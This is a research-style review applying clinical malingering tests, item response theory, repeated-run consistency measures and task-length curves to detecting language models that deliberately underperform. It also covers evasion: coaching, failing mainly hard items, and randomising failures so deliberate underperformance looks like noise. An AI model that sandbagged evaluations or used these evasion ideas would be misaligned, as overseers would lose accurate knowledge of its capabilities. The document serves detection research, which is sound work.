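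The most successful measure in Isler's study took into account which wrong answers people chose. It counted "gross errors", wrong answers that fewer than 5% of the non-litigating patients and controls had chosen. This count caught 56.7% of the fakers and wrongly flagged 7.8% of honest participants. The true false-positive rate is probably higher, because Isler chose both the list of rare answers and the cut-off using many of the same people.

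### Scores below chance

A forced-choice test requires an answer to every question. There are usually two options, so a person who knows none of the answers should get about half right by guessing. On 100 such questions, the chance of guessing fewer than 40 correctly is 1.8%. Someone who scores that low probably recognised many of the correct answers and avoided them. *A Retrospective Analysis of Rates of Malingering in a Forensic Psychiatry Practice* (2025) describes scores below chance as the best determinant of malingering on tests of effort.

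This reasoning only works if people who don't know the answer are equally likely to choose each option. If the wrong option is more tempting, a person with an honest misconception can also score below chance. Many forced-choice tests avoid this problem by asking simple questions, such as which of two five-digit numbers the person saw a few seconds earlier. Ordinary benchmark questions often have tempting wrong answers, so a language model could score below chance on them without faking incapacity.

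Few fakers score clearly below chance, because a person who knows all 100 answers would have to get more than 60 wrong, when even severely injured patients may get almost everything right. In *The effect of coaching on the simulated malingering of memory impairment*, Rüsseler, Brett and colleagues (2008) gave a 100-item picture-matching test to 33 patients with closed head injuries, most of them severe. The patients averaged 97.8. Healthy volunteers given simple instructions to fake brain injury averaged 88.1, well below the patients but far above chance.

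Clinicians therefore often use cut-offs based on what genuine patients can do. These catch more fakers, but failing one doesn't directly show that the person knew the answers. In Rüsseler and colleagues' study, such cut-offs caught 67% to 88% of fakers, but only 73% of the patients passed.

The share of fakers who score below chance varies widely between studies. Orthey and colleagues report that 40% to 60% do so in laboratory studies of forced-choice tests, and that the tests clear about 95% of genuine cases. Many of these studies concerned faked amnesia for an event such as a mock crime. Someone who claims to remember nothing has more reason to avoid every correct answer than someone who claims a poor memory, which may explain the higher rates. Isler cites a study of real referrals that found significantly below-chance scores in eight of 106 consecutive neuropsychological evaluations.

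How hard a test seems also affects how far people go in faking incapacity. In *Rates of below-chance performance in forced-choice symptom validity tests*, Greve, Binder and Bianchini (2009) compared three tests in 1,032 people undergoing forensic assessment. On two of the tests, sections that only seemed harder produced more below-chance scores. Orthey and colleagues describe a patient who had to recognise a number after 5, 10 or 15 seconds. He scored at chance after the shortest delay and below chance after the two longer ones, although a five-year-old had scored above chance at all three.

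These results show that at least some fakers do take difficulty into account, but get caught because they misjudge it. In an experiment by Orthey and colleagues, people pretended to be red-green colour-blind and had to pick out the green rectangle 100 times. For 36 of the participants, the colours varied from vivid to faint. Someone who really is red-green colour-blind should be guessing at every level, but for ten of the 36, accuracy varied significantly with vividness. Six did better on vivid colours and four did worse, so they disagreed about which colours a colour-blind person would find easier.

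Those participants had all tried to mix right and wrong answers at random, which keeps the total score near chance. In earlier studies, 45% to 50% of fakers reported doing this, while about 40% reported choosing wrong answers. People randomise imperfectly and tend to switch between right and wrong answers on about 60% of trials instead of 50%. With constant colours, counting these switches separated 37 fakers from simulated guessers moderately well, with an area under the curve of 0.69 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation). This method did not work reliably when the vividness varied.

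### What coaching changes

Coached fakers have learned something about the tests in advance. Suhr and Gunstad (2000), in *The Effects of Coaching on the Sensitivity and Specificity of Malingering Measures*, randomly assigned people to perform normally, to fake a head injury, or to fake one after a warning that the tests might detect faking. A forced-choice test caught 31.6% of the unwarned fakers but only 6.5% of the warned ones. A combination of measures from a word-list memory test caught 73.6% of the unwarned fakers and 84.8% of the warned ones, with no false positives.

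Suhr and Gunstad argue that patterns are harder to fake than totals. Anyone can pretend to remember fewer words, but it is hard to keep track of which words a person with a real injury would forget. For example, people with normal memory, head injuries or dementia all remember words from the beginning and end of a list better than words in the middle. Suhr and Gunstad cite an earlier study which found that fakers did not show this pattern.

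However, Suhr and Gunstad randomly assigned participants to fake or answer honestly, so both groups came from the same pool. A measure can flag none of the honest participants and still flag patients whose memory is genuinely poor. Rüsseler and colleagues based their cut-offs on patients and got much worse results from the German version of the same word-list test and another short memory test. No measure from either test caught more than 50.8% of the fakers, even with cut-offs that wrongly flagged a quarter of the patients.

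The kind of coaching matters too. Rüsseler and colleagues told one group of fakers about the symptoms of brain injury. They told another group the same things, but also advised them that tests that look easy probably are, and that they should perform consistently and avoid doing too badly. On the picture-matching test, the group told only about symptoms averaged 85.1, slightly below the uncoached fakers, while the group also advised about the tests averaged 93.7, much closer to the patients.

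Fakers can also evade detection by performance curves. Frederick and Foster found that coaching made faking harder to detect, and the rate of decay missed most of Isler's trained fakers even though he gave them no specific advice. Someone who knows the formula could beat it by failing mainly hard items. Isler did not publish the exact items behind his measures because he feared this would help fakers. Publishing test details is a particular concern with language models, because their training data may include those descriptions.

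### Careless answers

Not everyone who fails easy questions is trying to fail. People get tired, lose interest or rush, and their performance curves also flatten. On a two-option test, moderate faking and carelessness can produce exactly the same curve. Suppose an honest person's chance of passing an item is p. If they guess blindly on a share c of the items, their chance becomes

(1 − c)p + c/2

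If they choose the option that they believe is wrong on a share f of the items, it becomes

(1 − f)p + f(1 − p)

The two formulas are equal when f is half of c. A person who guesses on 80% of items therefore has the same expected accuracy at every difficulty as one who deliberately fails 40%. The curve reverses only when a person fakes on more than half of the items, because guessing cannot push accuracy below chance.

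*The Validity Indicator Profile*, the commercial successor to Frederick and Foster's test, addresses this by treating effort and intention separately. *Development and Validation of the Validity Indicator Profile* (Frederick and Crosby, 2000) describes four types of performance, which are "compliant" (high effort to answer correctly), "careless" (low effort to answer correctly), "malingering" (high effort to answer incorrectly) and "irrelevant" (low effort to answer incorrectly). *Performance Curve Classification of Invalid Responding on the Validity Indicator Profile* (Frederick, Crosby and Wynkoop, 2000) found support for these categories in data from 737 men awaiting criminal trial. It also studied the signs of carelessness by adding different amounts of randomness to computer-generated answers.

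Timing can help separate carelessness from faking. Chen and colleagues note that people who guess without effort usually answer quickly. Fakers often answer slowly. In Rüsseler and colleagues' study, people doing their best took 0.58 seconds on average to give a correct answer and patients took 0.87, while the three groups of fakers took between 1.13 and 1.66. Times varied widely among the fakers, so the averages are a poor guide to any one person.

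The position of failures in a test can also be informative. Chen and colleagues describe a model in which people answer according to their ability up to some point in the test and at random afterwards. Fatigue or loss of interest could produce this pattern, which would depend on the order of the questions rather than their difficulty.

### From people to other test-takers

Most of the fakers in these studies were volunteers instructed to fake. Researchers therefore know who was told to fake, but volunteers have much less at stake than claimants. Isler paid his nonclinical participants $15 and offered a chance to win $50, whereas a successful lawsuit may be worth millions. Volunteers also do not always follow the instructions. In a study that Isler cites, 10% of the instructed fakers admitted they had not faked at all, and another 54% had faked only some of the tests.

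The alternative is to study people whom clinicians already suspect. But researchers often identify these people by their below-chance scores, a method that probably overrepresents crude fakers. An incentive to fail is not enough to identify a faker. In Isler's study, patients seeking compensation did no worse on any measure than those who were not.

For these reasons, clinicians combine several tests with medical records, interviews and accounts from people who know the patient. They also consider medication, depression and fear of the assessment, all of which can lower the performance of a patient who isn't trying to deceive.

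The sensitivity figures from these studies should not be applied to language models, because they depend on how people imagine brain injury, how much they exaggerate and what they know about the tests. The arithmetic of guessing does carry over, as do the prediction that indiscriminate failure will flatten a performance curve and the need for a comparison group with genuine limitations. Clinicians can set their cut-offs using patients with documented injuries. The closest equivalent for a language model may be a group of less capable models, whose usefulness depends on how closely their own failures follow difficulty.

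## Evidence from benchmarks: how far model failures follow difficulty

Comparing a model with a group of less capable models is only useful if models ordinarily fail hard questions more often than easy ones. Researchers can test this by hiding some of the answers in a response matrix, estimating the models' abilities and the questions' difficulties from the rest, and predicting the hidden answers.

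### Predicting unseen answers

Luo and colleagues ran this test on their medical questions, using a method they call MedIRT. They hid 20% of the answers. IRT correctly predicted 81.2% of the hidden answers when they used all 1,100 questions, and 83.3% when they used only the 645 that passed their check that questions measure a single ability. Part of that gain may come from dropping the least predictable questions.

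They report no simple baseline, but one can be estimated from their accuracy figures. The 71 models answered about 45% of the questions correctly on average, so always predicting failure would be right about 55% of the time. IRT does much better than that. A more demanding baseline would predict the most common outcome for each question, which uses difficulty but ignores ability. Without that comparison, it isn't clear how much the ability estimates improve the predictions.

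MedIRT's prediction accuracy of 83% is compatible with a very good IRT fit, because the outcome is nearly a coin flip when an item's difficulty is close to a model's ability. In the earlier example of a model with θ = 1 and ten items with difficulties from −2.25 to 2.25, someone who knew all the true probabilities and always predicted the likelier outcome would still be right only 83% of the time. The same accuracy could also come from a mediocre fit on questions that happen to be easy to predict. A better test would compare predicted probabilities with actual pass rates. If the fit is good, for example, models should pass about 90% of the items on which IRT gives them a 90% chance.

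Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Benchmarks?*, tried to predict the answers of only 12 models, but on 41,871 items from 11 benchmarks. Four conventional ways of fitting IRT predicted 71% to 72% of the hidden answers correctly, which may be no better than always predicting a pass. The paper also reports F1 scores, which measure how well a method identifies passes. Together with the accuracy figures, these imply that the models passed somewhere between 58% and 78% of the hidden items.

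Zhou and colleagues' own method, which uses neural networks to estimate abilities and item properties, reached 80%. It predicts with the same formula as the conventional fits, so the improvement must come from better estimates. When IRT predicts badly, the cause may be poor estimates rather than model failures that don't follow difficulty.

Their results also show that many benchmarks have almost no items that are hard for strong models. The hardest items rarely had a difficulty above 1, while strong models such as DeepSeek-V3 had abilities well above 3. These benchmarks therefore provide little evidence about whether such models fail hard items more often. To test this, an evaluator needs some items that are hard for the model.

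Hofmann and colleagues tested whether a model's ability on one benchmark predicts its rank on another that targets the same capability. In six comparisons with other methods, theirs reduced the average error by 0.1 to 9.9 ranks. The largest gain was over a method that used only ten items. Fitting a single ability across all six of their benchmarks worked less well than fitting a separate ability for each.

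### 192 models on eight safety benchmarks

The cohort that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues assembled in 2026 is much larger. It ranges from small open-weight models with a billion parameters to models with about a trillion, and includes proprietary models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. The researchers asked each question through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models. They set the temperature to zero, which makes answers as repeatable as possible, and limited each answer to 1,024 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). They then scored the answers with the method that each benchmark prescribes:

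| Benchmark | Behaviour it rewards | Scoring method | Items kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | Refusing harmful requests | Search for set phrases | 520 |
| HarmBench | Refusing harmful requests | Language model | 296 |
| SORRY-Bench | Refusing harmful requests | Specially trained language model | 438 |
| Do-Not-Answer | Refusing harmful requests | Classifier | 802 |
| Adversarial Humanities Benchmark | Refusing harmful requests | Language model | 676 |
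| OR-Bench-Hard | Answering harmless requests that look harmful | Language model | 1,318 |
| Health-ORSC | Handling health requests safely in context | Search for set phrases | 200 |
| TruthfulQA | Answering truthfully | Similarity to reference answers | 817 |

Some of the roughly tenfold spread in discrimination within each benchmark is probably estimation error. One statistical test rejected equal discrimination on all eight benchmarks. But the Bayesian information criterion favoured equal discrimination on seven of them, which Fonseca Rivera and colleagues attributed to its heavy penalty on extra parameters. They kept the more flexible model.

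They also tested how well their item values predict the answers of new models. They repeatedly calibrated the items on four-fifths of a 134-model subset and calculated the probability of the remaining models' answers. Their figures work out at an average probability per answer (a geometric mean) of 66% with one ability covering all eight benchmarks and 68% with three abilities, compared with 50% for coin flips. A single ability was always likely to fit these benchmarks poorly, because models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones, which lowers their scores on OR-Bench-Hard.

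A model's answers to a few well-chosen items can predict its score on a whole benchmark, which suggests that models tend to find the same items hard. On HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, about ten items chosen to suit each model's ability ranked models almost as the full benchmark did, with correlations of 0.92 to 0.94. These items also estimated the full score with 18% to 34% less error than ten random items. This advantage shrinks as tests get longer. With 50 items, random selection did at least as well on five of the eight benchmarks tested.

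Individual answers are much less predictable than total scores. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found 41 pairs of models whose abilities were too similar for a 40-item test to separate on any benchmark. These pairs still disagreed on a median of 1,052 items, about a fifth of the total. This much disagreement can occur even when IRT fits perfectly. If two models each have an 88% chance of passing an item and their answers are independent, they will disagree about it 21% of the time. But when the researchers retested models on Do-Not-Answer, the results rarely changed, so many of the disagreements between matched models are probably lasting differences.

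The ordinary models also provide a check on l_z. On 196 HarmBench items, a tenth of the 171 models had an l_z of −0.87 or below. In a standard normal distribution, the cutoff for the lowest tenth is −1.28, so improbable patterns were somewhat rarer than that distribution implies. This is not surprising, because estimating ability from the same answers narrows the spread of l_z, and the same models helped calibrate the items. The result concerns refusals and may not carry over to tests of knowledge or skill.

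### Models that seem insensitive to difficulty

In the medical study, Luo and colleagues sorted the questions into five tiers, from extremely easy to extremely hard, and calculated each model's accuracy in each tier to give a difficulty profile. Mistral 7B Instruct, one of the weakest models, fell steadily from 73.1% on the easiest tier to 2.6% on the hardest. GPT-5, the strongest, also declined steadily, reaching 65.8% on the hardest tier. Some other models appeared not to follow difficulty.

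Luo and colleagues call a model "difficulty-insensitive" if its accuracy rises at any step from one difficulty tier to the next harder one. Their most prominent example is codex-mini, an OpenAI programming model that ranked third overall. It scored 88.5% on the extremely easy questions and 98.1% on the easy ones.

Luo and colleagues don't state how many questions each tier has, but their percentages narrow down the possibilities. Codex-mini's score of 88.5% on the extremely easy questions matches 46 passes out of 52. Nearly all the reported rises from that tier to the next fit a second tier of about 208 questions. The two tiers can't both have 52 questions, because each question would then be worth 1.9 points, and some other models' scores rose by 0.5 or 2.4 points. If the second tier has 208 questions, codex-mini's score of 98.1% there means that it failed four of 208 easy questions, compared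 with six of 52 extremely easy ones.

This is a larger anomaly than six failures against one. If all 260 questions were equally hard for codex-mini, at least six of its ten failures would land in the smaller tier only about 0.5% of the time. The smaller tier should also have been easier, which makes the result even more surprising. But codex-mini had the largest such rise among 71 models, and with that many models, at least one striking result is much more likely to occur by chance.

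Most of the other cases are weaker. The study lists 35 of the 71 models as difficulty-insensitive, including several whose rise rounds to 0.0 points. For all but one of these models, the rises occur only at the ends of the difficulty scale. Twenty-one models, all ranked between 3rd and 39th, did better on the easy tier than on the extremely easy one. Models this capable pass most questions in both tiers, so a few failures can reverse the order. If a model's true chance of passing is 98% on 52 extremely easy questions and 96% on 208 easy ones, its two scores will be level or in the wrong order about 22% of the time.

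Differences in discrimination could also produce these reversals. Suppose that the tiers follow the fitted difficulties and that a model has an ability of 2, close to codex-mini's average. On an item with b = −2.7 and a discrimination of 0.4, its chance of passing is 87%. On an item with b = −1 and a discrimination of 2, its chance is 99.8%. The item with the lower difficulty value is harder for this model because success on it depends only weakly on ability. The two-parameter model can therefore predict a profile like codex-mini's, and l_z would not indicate misfit. An evaluator should compare accuracy in each tier with the accuracy that the two-parameter model predicts, instead of assuming that accuracy must fall at every step.

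Checking whether other strong models failed the same six questions would help to show whether the cause lies in the questions or in codex-mini.

### Unreadable answers and lucky guesses

A version of CodeLlama 7B adapted for Solidity, a programming language for blockchain contracts, was the only model that did better on medium questions (13.7%) than on easy ones (9.6%). Luo and colleagues present this as a striking case of insensitivity to difficulty, but random guessing among ten options would average 10%. The model probably failed to give a readable answer to many of the questions.

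The scoring method makes this plausible. The prompt told models to reply with only a single letter, and a program then extracted the answer. The program accepted some variations, such as "Answer: C", but returned an error if it found conflicting answers or no recognisable one. Luo and colleagues scored these errors as wrong answers. If a model's replies are often unreadable regardless of the question, its accuracy will be low and nearly flat across the tiers, even if it knows the answers to more of the easy questions than the hard ones. Counting the unreadable replies in each tier would show whether this happened.

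Luo and colleagues suggest that difficulty-insensitive models may respond to the familiar surface form of a question. They acknowledge that their method can detect this insensitivity but not its cause, yet in their practical advice they treat sensitivity to surface format as the cause of these models' errors. The evidence doesn't support that conclusion for the 35 models as a group, and many of them may need no special explanation.

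A similar problem affects their person-fit results. They calculated a version of l_z for each model on each topic and found that misfit was most common among weak models. The misfitting models often correctly answered at least three questions that fewer than 20% of models passed. Luo and colleagues again attribute this to sensitivity to format, but lucky guesses are a simpler explanation. Their two-parameter model makes no allowance for guessing. With a discrimination of 1.5, it gives an AI model with θ = −1.5 a 1% chance of passing an item with b = 1.5, while a blind guess among four options succeeds 25% of the time.

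### Difficulty for people and difficulty for models

So far, "easy" has meant easy for other language models, but people often find different questions easy. *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning* (Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues, 2026) compared 931 high-school students with six chatbots on a 22-question chemistry test. The chatbots were an older and a newer version from each of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The researchers gave each chatbot the test as a PDF 20 times and asked for a list of answers.

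The two groups had similar overall scores, with the students averaging 71% and the chatbots 76%, but they did well on different questions:

| Question | Students who passed | Chatbot runs that passed |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 92% | 48% |
| 7 | 97% | 67% |
| 8 | 97% | 99% |
| 17 | 48% | 98% |
| 19 | 37% | 80% |
| 22 | 66% | 24% |

Across all 22 questions, the correlation between the students' and the chatbots' pass rates is about −0.07. With so few questions, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.4, but it is unlikely to be strongly positive. An evaluator who used the students' results as a baseline would find the chatbots' failures on questions 6 and 7 suspicious. However, the chatbots may have misread some of the test's figures and formulas.

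Zeinfeld and colleagues then looked for differential item functioning by comparing students and chatbots with similar scores on the rest of the test. A method based on logistic regression flagged ten of the 22 chemistry questions, six of which were harder for the chatbots. It also flagged ten of the 40 questions in the quantitative section of a university entrance exam. The researchers treated the flagged questions as possible cases, and checked for false alarms by repeating the analysis with random groups of students in place of the chatbots.

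The 120 sets of chatbot answers came from only six chatbots, each run 20 times. Runs of the same chatbot are likely to share mistakes, so the group is less varied than its size suggests. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, note that, in general, questioning one model repeatedly can reduce the noise in its results but does not add independent test-takers. The differences on the chemistry test may therefore be specific to these six chatbots rather than true of language models in general.

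On medical licensing exams, models fail somewhat more often on questions that humans find harder, but the relationship is weak. Xiong, Walker and Jiang (2026), in *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction*, gave 13 open-weight models 667 questions from an exam for doctors and 528 from one for physician assistants. They correlated whether each model answered correctly with how hard human candidates had found the question, and the highest correlation on each exam was only 0.27. The probability that a model assigned to the correct option tracked human difficulty more closely, with best correlations of 0.33 and 0.39.

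These correlations probably understate the relationship, since one right or wrong answer is a crude measure of how hard a question is for a model. Pooling answers from many models should give a better measure. But in a study cited by Xiong and colleagues that did this for database questions, the estimated difficulty still had a correlation of only 0.35 with difficulty for real students.

Models can do somewhat better when asked directly which questions people would find hard. The best open-weight model in the study picked the harder of two questions about 64% of the time, and more than 80% of the time when the gap in difficulty was largest. Combining such comparisons with the models' own answers and simple features of the questions gave the most accurate predictions, which correlated with human difficulty at 0.45 on the doctors' exam and 0.49 on the other. Direct ratings by Claude Opus 5,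 a stronger proprietary model, did about equally well. A model that tried to imitate a weaker human candidate would therefore often misjudge which questions to get wrong.

For a benchmark of short questions, an evaluator should usually take the difficulty baseline from other models and run the test the same way as during calibration. Takayama and Shimizu combined results on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from two public leaderboards that use different procedures. One recorded the probability that a model gave to the correct option, and the other recorded whether its answer was right. They found that estimated ability differed systematically between the two. An evaluator who overlooks such a difference could mistake a change in procedure for a change in the model.

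### Human completion time as difficulty

Many evaluations now test agents, which are language models that carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as a web browser or a command line. Running these tasks is expensive, so evaluators often have too few model results to estimate each task's difficulty. They can instead measure how long each task takes a skilled person.

Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, used this approach in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). They timed people on tasks that mostly involved software, and ran AI agents on the same tasks. For each agent they fitted a logistic curve:

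P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log h − log t)))

Here t is the time the task takes a person, and h is the agent's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The slope β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The formula resembles the two-parameter IRT model, with log h as the ability and log t as the difficulty, except that the slope belongs to the agent instead of the item. The curve therefore does not account for some tasks discriminating better than others.

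Unlike an IRT calibration, this measure is unaffected if many of the available models fail the same task on purpose, which is a clear advantage for detecting deliberate failure.

The time a task takes humans is a good predictor of agents' average success. Kwa and colleagues found that the logarithm of this time accounted for about 83% of the variation in average success rates across tasks. The remaining 17% comes from other differences between tasks, chance, and errors in the timings. For example, agents did worse than time alone would predict on "messier" tasks, which have more of the complications of real work. A single attempt by one agent is much harder to predict than the average. When a task's length equals the agent's horizon, the curve gives the agent a 50% chance of success.

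Human time also depends on who does the task. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to work on METR's own software as the people who regularly maintained it. A task that takes a maintainer a few minutes could take a newcomer an hour, mainly because the code is unfamiliar, so its difficulty rating would depend as much on who was timed as on the task itself.

### A constant chance of failure

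The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation for the decline in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). Suppose that a task consists of many small steps, that one unrecovered mistake ruins the whole task, and that the risk of such a mistake is the same for every minute of human working time. This is a constant-hazard model, and it gives success rates a half-life T, like that of a radioactive substance:

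P(success) = 2^(−t/T)

With a half-life of 60 minutes, the agent has about a 1.2% chance of failing in each minute of the task. Its chance of success is 84% on a 15-minute task, 50% on a 60-minute task and 25% on a 120-minute task. It would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks that take a person less than a minute.

Ord's model has only one parameter for each agent, whereas METR's curve has two. The following table compares it with a METR curve that has the same 60-minute horizon and a slope of 1:

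| Human completion time | Constant hazard | Logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 84% | 80% |
| 60 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 2 hours | 25% | 33% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 20% |
| 8 hours | 0.4% | 11% |

The two are hard to tell apart on short tasks. METR estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the strongest models of early 2025, had a 50% horizon of just under an hour and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. Under a constant hazard, the 80% horizon would be just under a third of the 50% horizon, or slightly less than 20 minutes. That is reasonably close to METR's 15 minutes, given the uncertainty in both estimates.

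The logistic curve and the constant-hazard model make very different predictions for tasks much longer than the horizon. An 11% success rate on eight-hour tasks would fit the logistic curve but not a constant hazard of this size. One possible explanation for such a result is that the risk of failure falls as a task goes on, for instance because an agent that has got through the early stages has probably understood the task. Another is that tasks of the same length vary in difficulty. Even if every task had its own constant hazard, the average success rate would then fall more slowly than a single half-life predicts, because the agent would succeed more often on the easier long tasks.

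Either curve can serve as a difficulty baseline. Under the constant-hazard model, an agent with a half-life of 60 minutes should fail about three out of 20 independent 15-minute tasks, so three failures need no special explanation. Ten or more failures would happen about once in 2,500 such tests. The curves predict how many tasks of a given length an agent will fail, but not which ones or whether it would fail the same ones on a second attempt.

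## Evidence from repeated runs: whether a failure is random

Suppose a model takes a benchmark once and fails two items, A and B. An evaluator then runs each item 30 times. The model fails A all 30 times but B only nine times. The two failures looked identical on the first run, but the model reliably fails A and usually passes B, so its first failure on B was partly bad luck.

A single failure isn't enough to tell these cases apart. A failure is certain if the model always fails the item and has a 30% chance if the model usually passes it, so one failure favours the first explanation by only 3.3 to 1. If a benchmark had ten items like A and 100 like B, one run would produce about 40 failures, about 30 of them on items the model usually passes. Three failures in a row on the same item would favour the first explanation by 37 to 1.

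Even 30 runs leave some doubt about an item's true failure rate, which could plausibly be as low as 88% for A and anywhere from 17% to 48% for B.

### Splitting error into bias and variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used repeated runs to study whether AI systems fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving inconsistently. They split a model's error on each question into two parts:

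error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one. Variance measures how much its individual answers scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the total error that comes from variance, with both sums taken over all the questions:

error-incoherence = Σ variance / Σ error

A value of 0 means the model makes the same errors on every run, and a value of 1 means none of its error is consistent across runs.

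With pass/fail scoring, a model that fails an item with probability f has an error of f, a squared bias of f² and a variance of f(1 − f). Item A has a squared bias of 1 and no variance. Item B has a squared bias of 0.09 and a variance of 0.21, so its error-incoherence is 70%, equal to its pass rate. The error-incoherence of the two items together is 16% (0.21 / 1.3), because A contributes most of the error.

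On multiple-choice questions, error-incoherence also depends on which wrong options the model chooses. The following table uses the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's answer and the right one across all four options:

| Answers over many runs | Pass rate | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same wrong option | 0% | 2.00 | 0 | 0% |
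| Spread evenly over the three wrong options | 0% | 1.33 | 0.67 | 33% |
| Spread evenly over all four options | 25% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 50% |
| Right 70% of the time, otherwise one wrong option | 70% | 0.18 | 0.42 | 70% |

In the second row the model fails every time without settling on one answer, which suggests guessing more than a fixed misconception. An evaluator who records only passes and failures would miss this. Hägele and colleagues measured distance with the Kullback-Leibler divergence instead of the Brier score in their main multiple-choice results, but they found the same trends with both.

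### What the Hot Mess study found

The study tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini, which were leading reasoning models in summer 2025, and Qwen3, a family of open-weight models with up to 32 billion parameters. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. The tasks included MMLU, difficult science questions from GPQA, 500 software problems from SWE-bench, and questions about AI safety, such as whether the model would accept being disconnected.

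Hägele and colleagues collected at least 30 answers per question. For GPQA and MMLU, they used ten different sets of example questions in the prompt and collected three answers with each. Some of the variance therefore reflects sensitivity to the examples, and a model might have been more consistent with a fixed prompt. They also collected 100 answers per GPQA question from o3-mini to check how many were enough. Estimates for the whole benchmark settled at around 30 answers per question, but estimates for individual questions may not have.

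Hägele and colleagues' most robust finding is that error-incoherence rises with the length of the reasoning or, on software tasks, with the number of actions. Because models also reason for longer on harder questions, they split the attempts at each question into a shorter and a longer half. The longer half had much higher error-incoherence, although accuracy was similar. Giving models a larger reasoning budget, however, raised accuracy and slightly lowered error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4.

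*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) reports that reasoning makes errors more consistent, which seems to contradict the main finding. Both results could be true if more room to reason makes a model's errors more consistent overall, while its longest attempts at any given question remain its least consistent.

Hägele and colleagues sorted 5,700 MMLU questions into groups by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them. Larger models were more accurate in every group. Their errors were more consistent than those of smaller models on the easiest questions, and tended to be less consistent on the hardest, although that trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, small networks of 47,000 to 5 million parameters learned to imitate an optimisation algorithm. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance.

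The result on easy questions is the most relevant to an evaluator. It suggests that a capable model that fails an easy question will often fail it again, so a repeated failure of this kind is not suspicious in itself. Wrong answer keys may explain part of the pattern. Hägele and colleagues assume for simplicity that every key is right, but a model that correctly answers a mislabelled question on every run would be marked wrong every time, and its error would count as pure bias.

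They also tested the effect of averaging up to 32 answers at a time, using 320 answers per GPQA question from o4-mini. Variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers averaged, and bias did not change. Averaging seven answers to item B would reduce its variance from 0.21 to 0.03, but averaging would not help with item A.

### Whether consistent errors show a wrong aim

Hägele and colleagues associate bias with systematic misalignment, meaning the consistent pursuit of a wrong objective. A wrong objective may well make a model fail consistently, but consistent failure isn't enough to show that a model has one.

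The blogger RobertM makes this objection in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, which distinguishes between bias caused by a lack of ability and bias in what a model tends to pursue. The smallest networks in the optimisation experiment were biased because they could not follow the algorithm, not because they had another goal. Lack of ability also explains bias on any item that is too hard for a model. A model with θ = 1 has less than a 5% chance of passing an item with a = 1.5 and b = 3. Even if the runs were independent, it would fail all 30 about 23% of the time.

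Models also repeat ordinary mistakes. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls an error self-consistent if 15 sampled answers and the model's default answer are all wrong and mean the same thing. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors* cites a study of GPQA-Diamond in which OpenAI's gpt-4.1 was wrong on 48% of the questions where more than 80% of its answers agreed.

A strategic explanation therefore requires consistent failures on items that the model should pass according to the difficulty baseline. The number of failures also matters. The nine or ten failures expected on 200 easy items in the earlier example could occur on the same items in every run, so their stability alone would not make them suspicious. To judge whether that stability is unusual, an evaluator would also need repeated answers from the calibration cohort.

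The baseline may also be unreliable for some items. In *Are Benchmarks Reliable?*, Hu, Liang and colleagues (2026) took 20 answers per question from each of six Qwen3 models and tested whether stronger models were at least as likely to pass. They flagged a question if weaker models beat stronger ones in a pattern that would occur by chance no more than 5% of the time. They flagged 56% of GPQA questions but only 8% of questions on MATH, a mathematics benchmark. They treat a flag as a reason to review a question, not as proof of a defect. Still, for more than half of GPQA questions, an evaluator can't safely assume that a stronger model should do better.

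### Purposeful behaviour that looks random

A model can also pursue an aim by acting at random. A commenter on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* points out that the best strategy in many games is to randomise, so an optimal player would score as highly incoherent. In the studies described earlier, many people who faked incapacity also tried to mix right and wrong answers at random.

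One of the study's authors replied to RobertM that a deceptive schemer "maps cleanly onto bias-dominated failures", because it would consistently achieve an outcome its developers don't want. This is true only if the evaluator measures the outcome the model is aiming for. Suppose a model could pass all 200 easy items but deliberately fails each one with a probability of 30%. Its total would stay close to 140 on every run, with a standard deviation of about 6.5, but its failures on each item would be inconsistent, like those on item B, with an error-incoherence of 70%.

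### Other criticisms and the authors' replies

RobertM also argues that the results on model size are mixed at best. For Gemma 3, a family of models from Google, error-incoherence fell with size on four of the five groups of questions. Error-incoherence is also a proportion, so a model that rarely fails can still have a high value. Hägele and colleagues accepted some of these points. One of them wrote that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name for what they had studied. In a revised blog post, they describe the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent.

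Models make more mistakes on harder tasks, which led another commenter to call the main finding trivially obvious. But more mistakes do not automatically mean that variance makes up a larger share of the error. If all items in a group had the same failure rate, error-incoherence under pass/fail scoring would equal the pass rate, so it would fall as the items got harder. The rise in error-incoherence on long software tasks is therefore a real finding about how failures are distributed.

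The cause of that rise is less clear. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that a long chain of plausible reasoning can justify more of the answer options than a short one. If so, longer attempts would vary more because of the questions, whichever model was answering. This is a good reason not to conclude that longer reasoning causes inconsistency, but it matters less to an evaluator who only wants to predict where unstable failures will occur.

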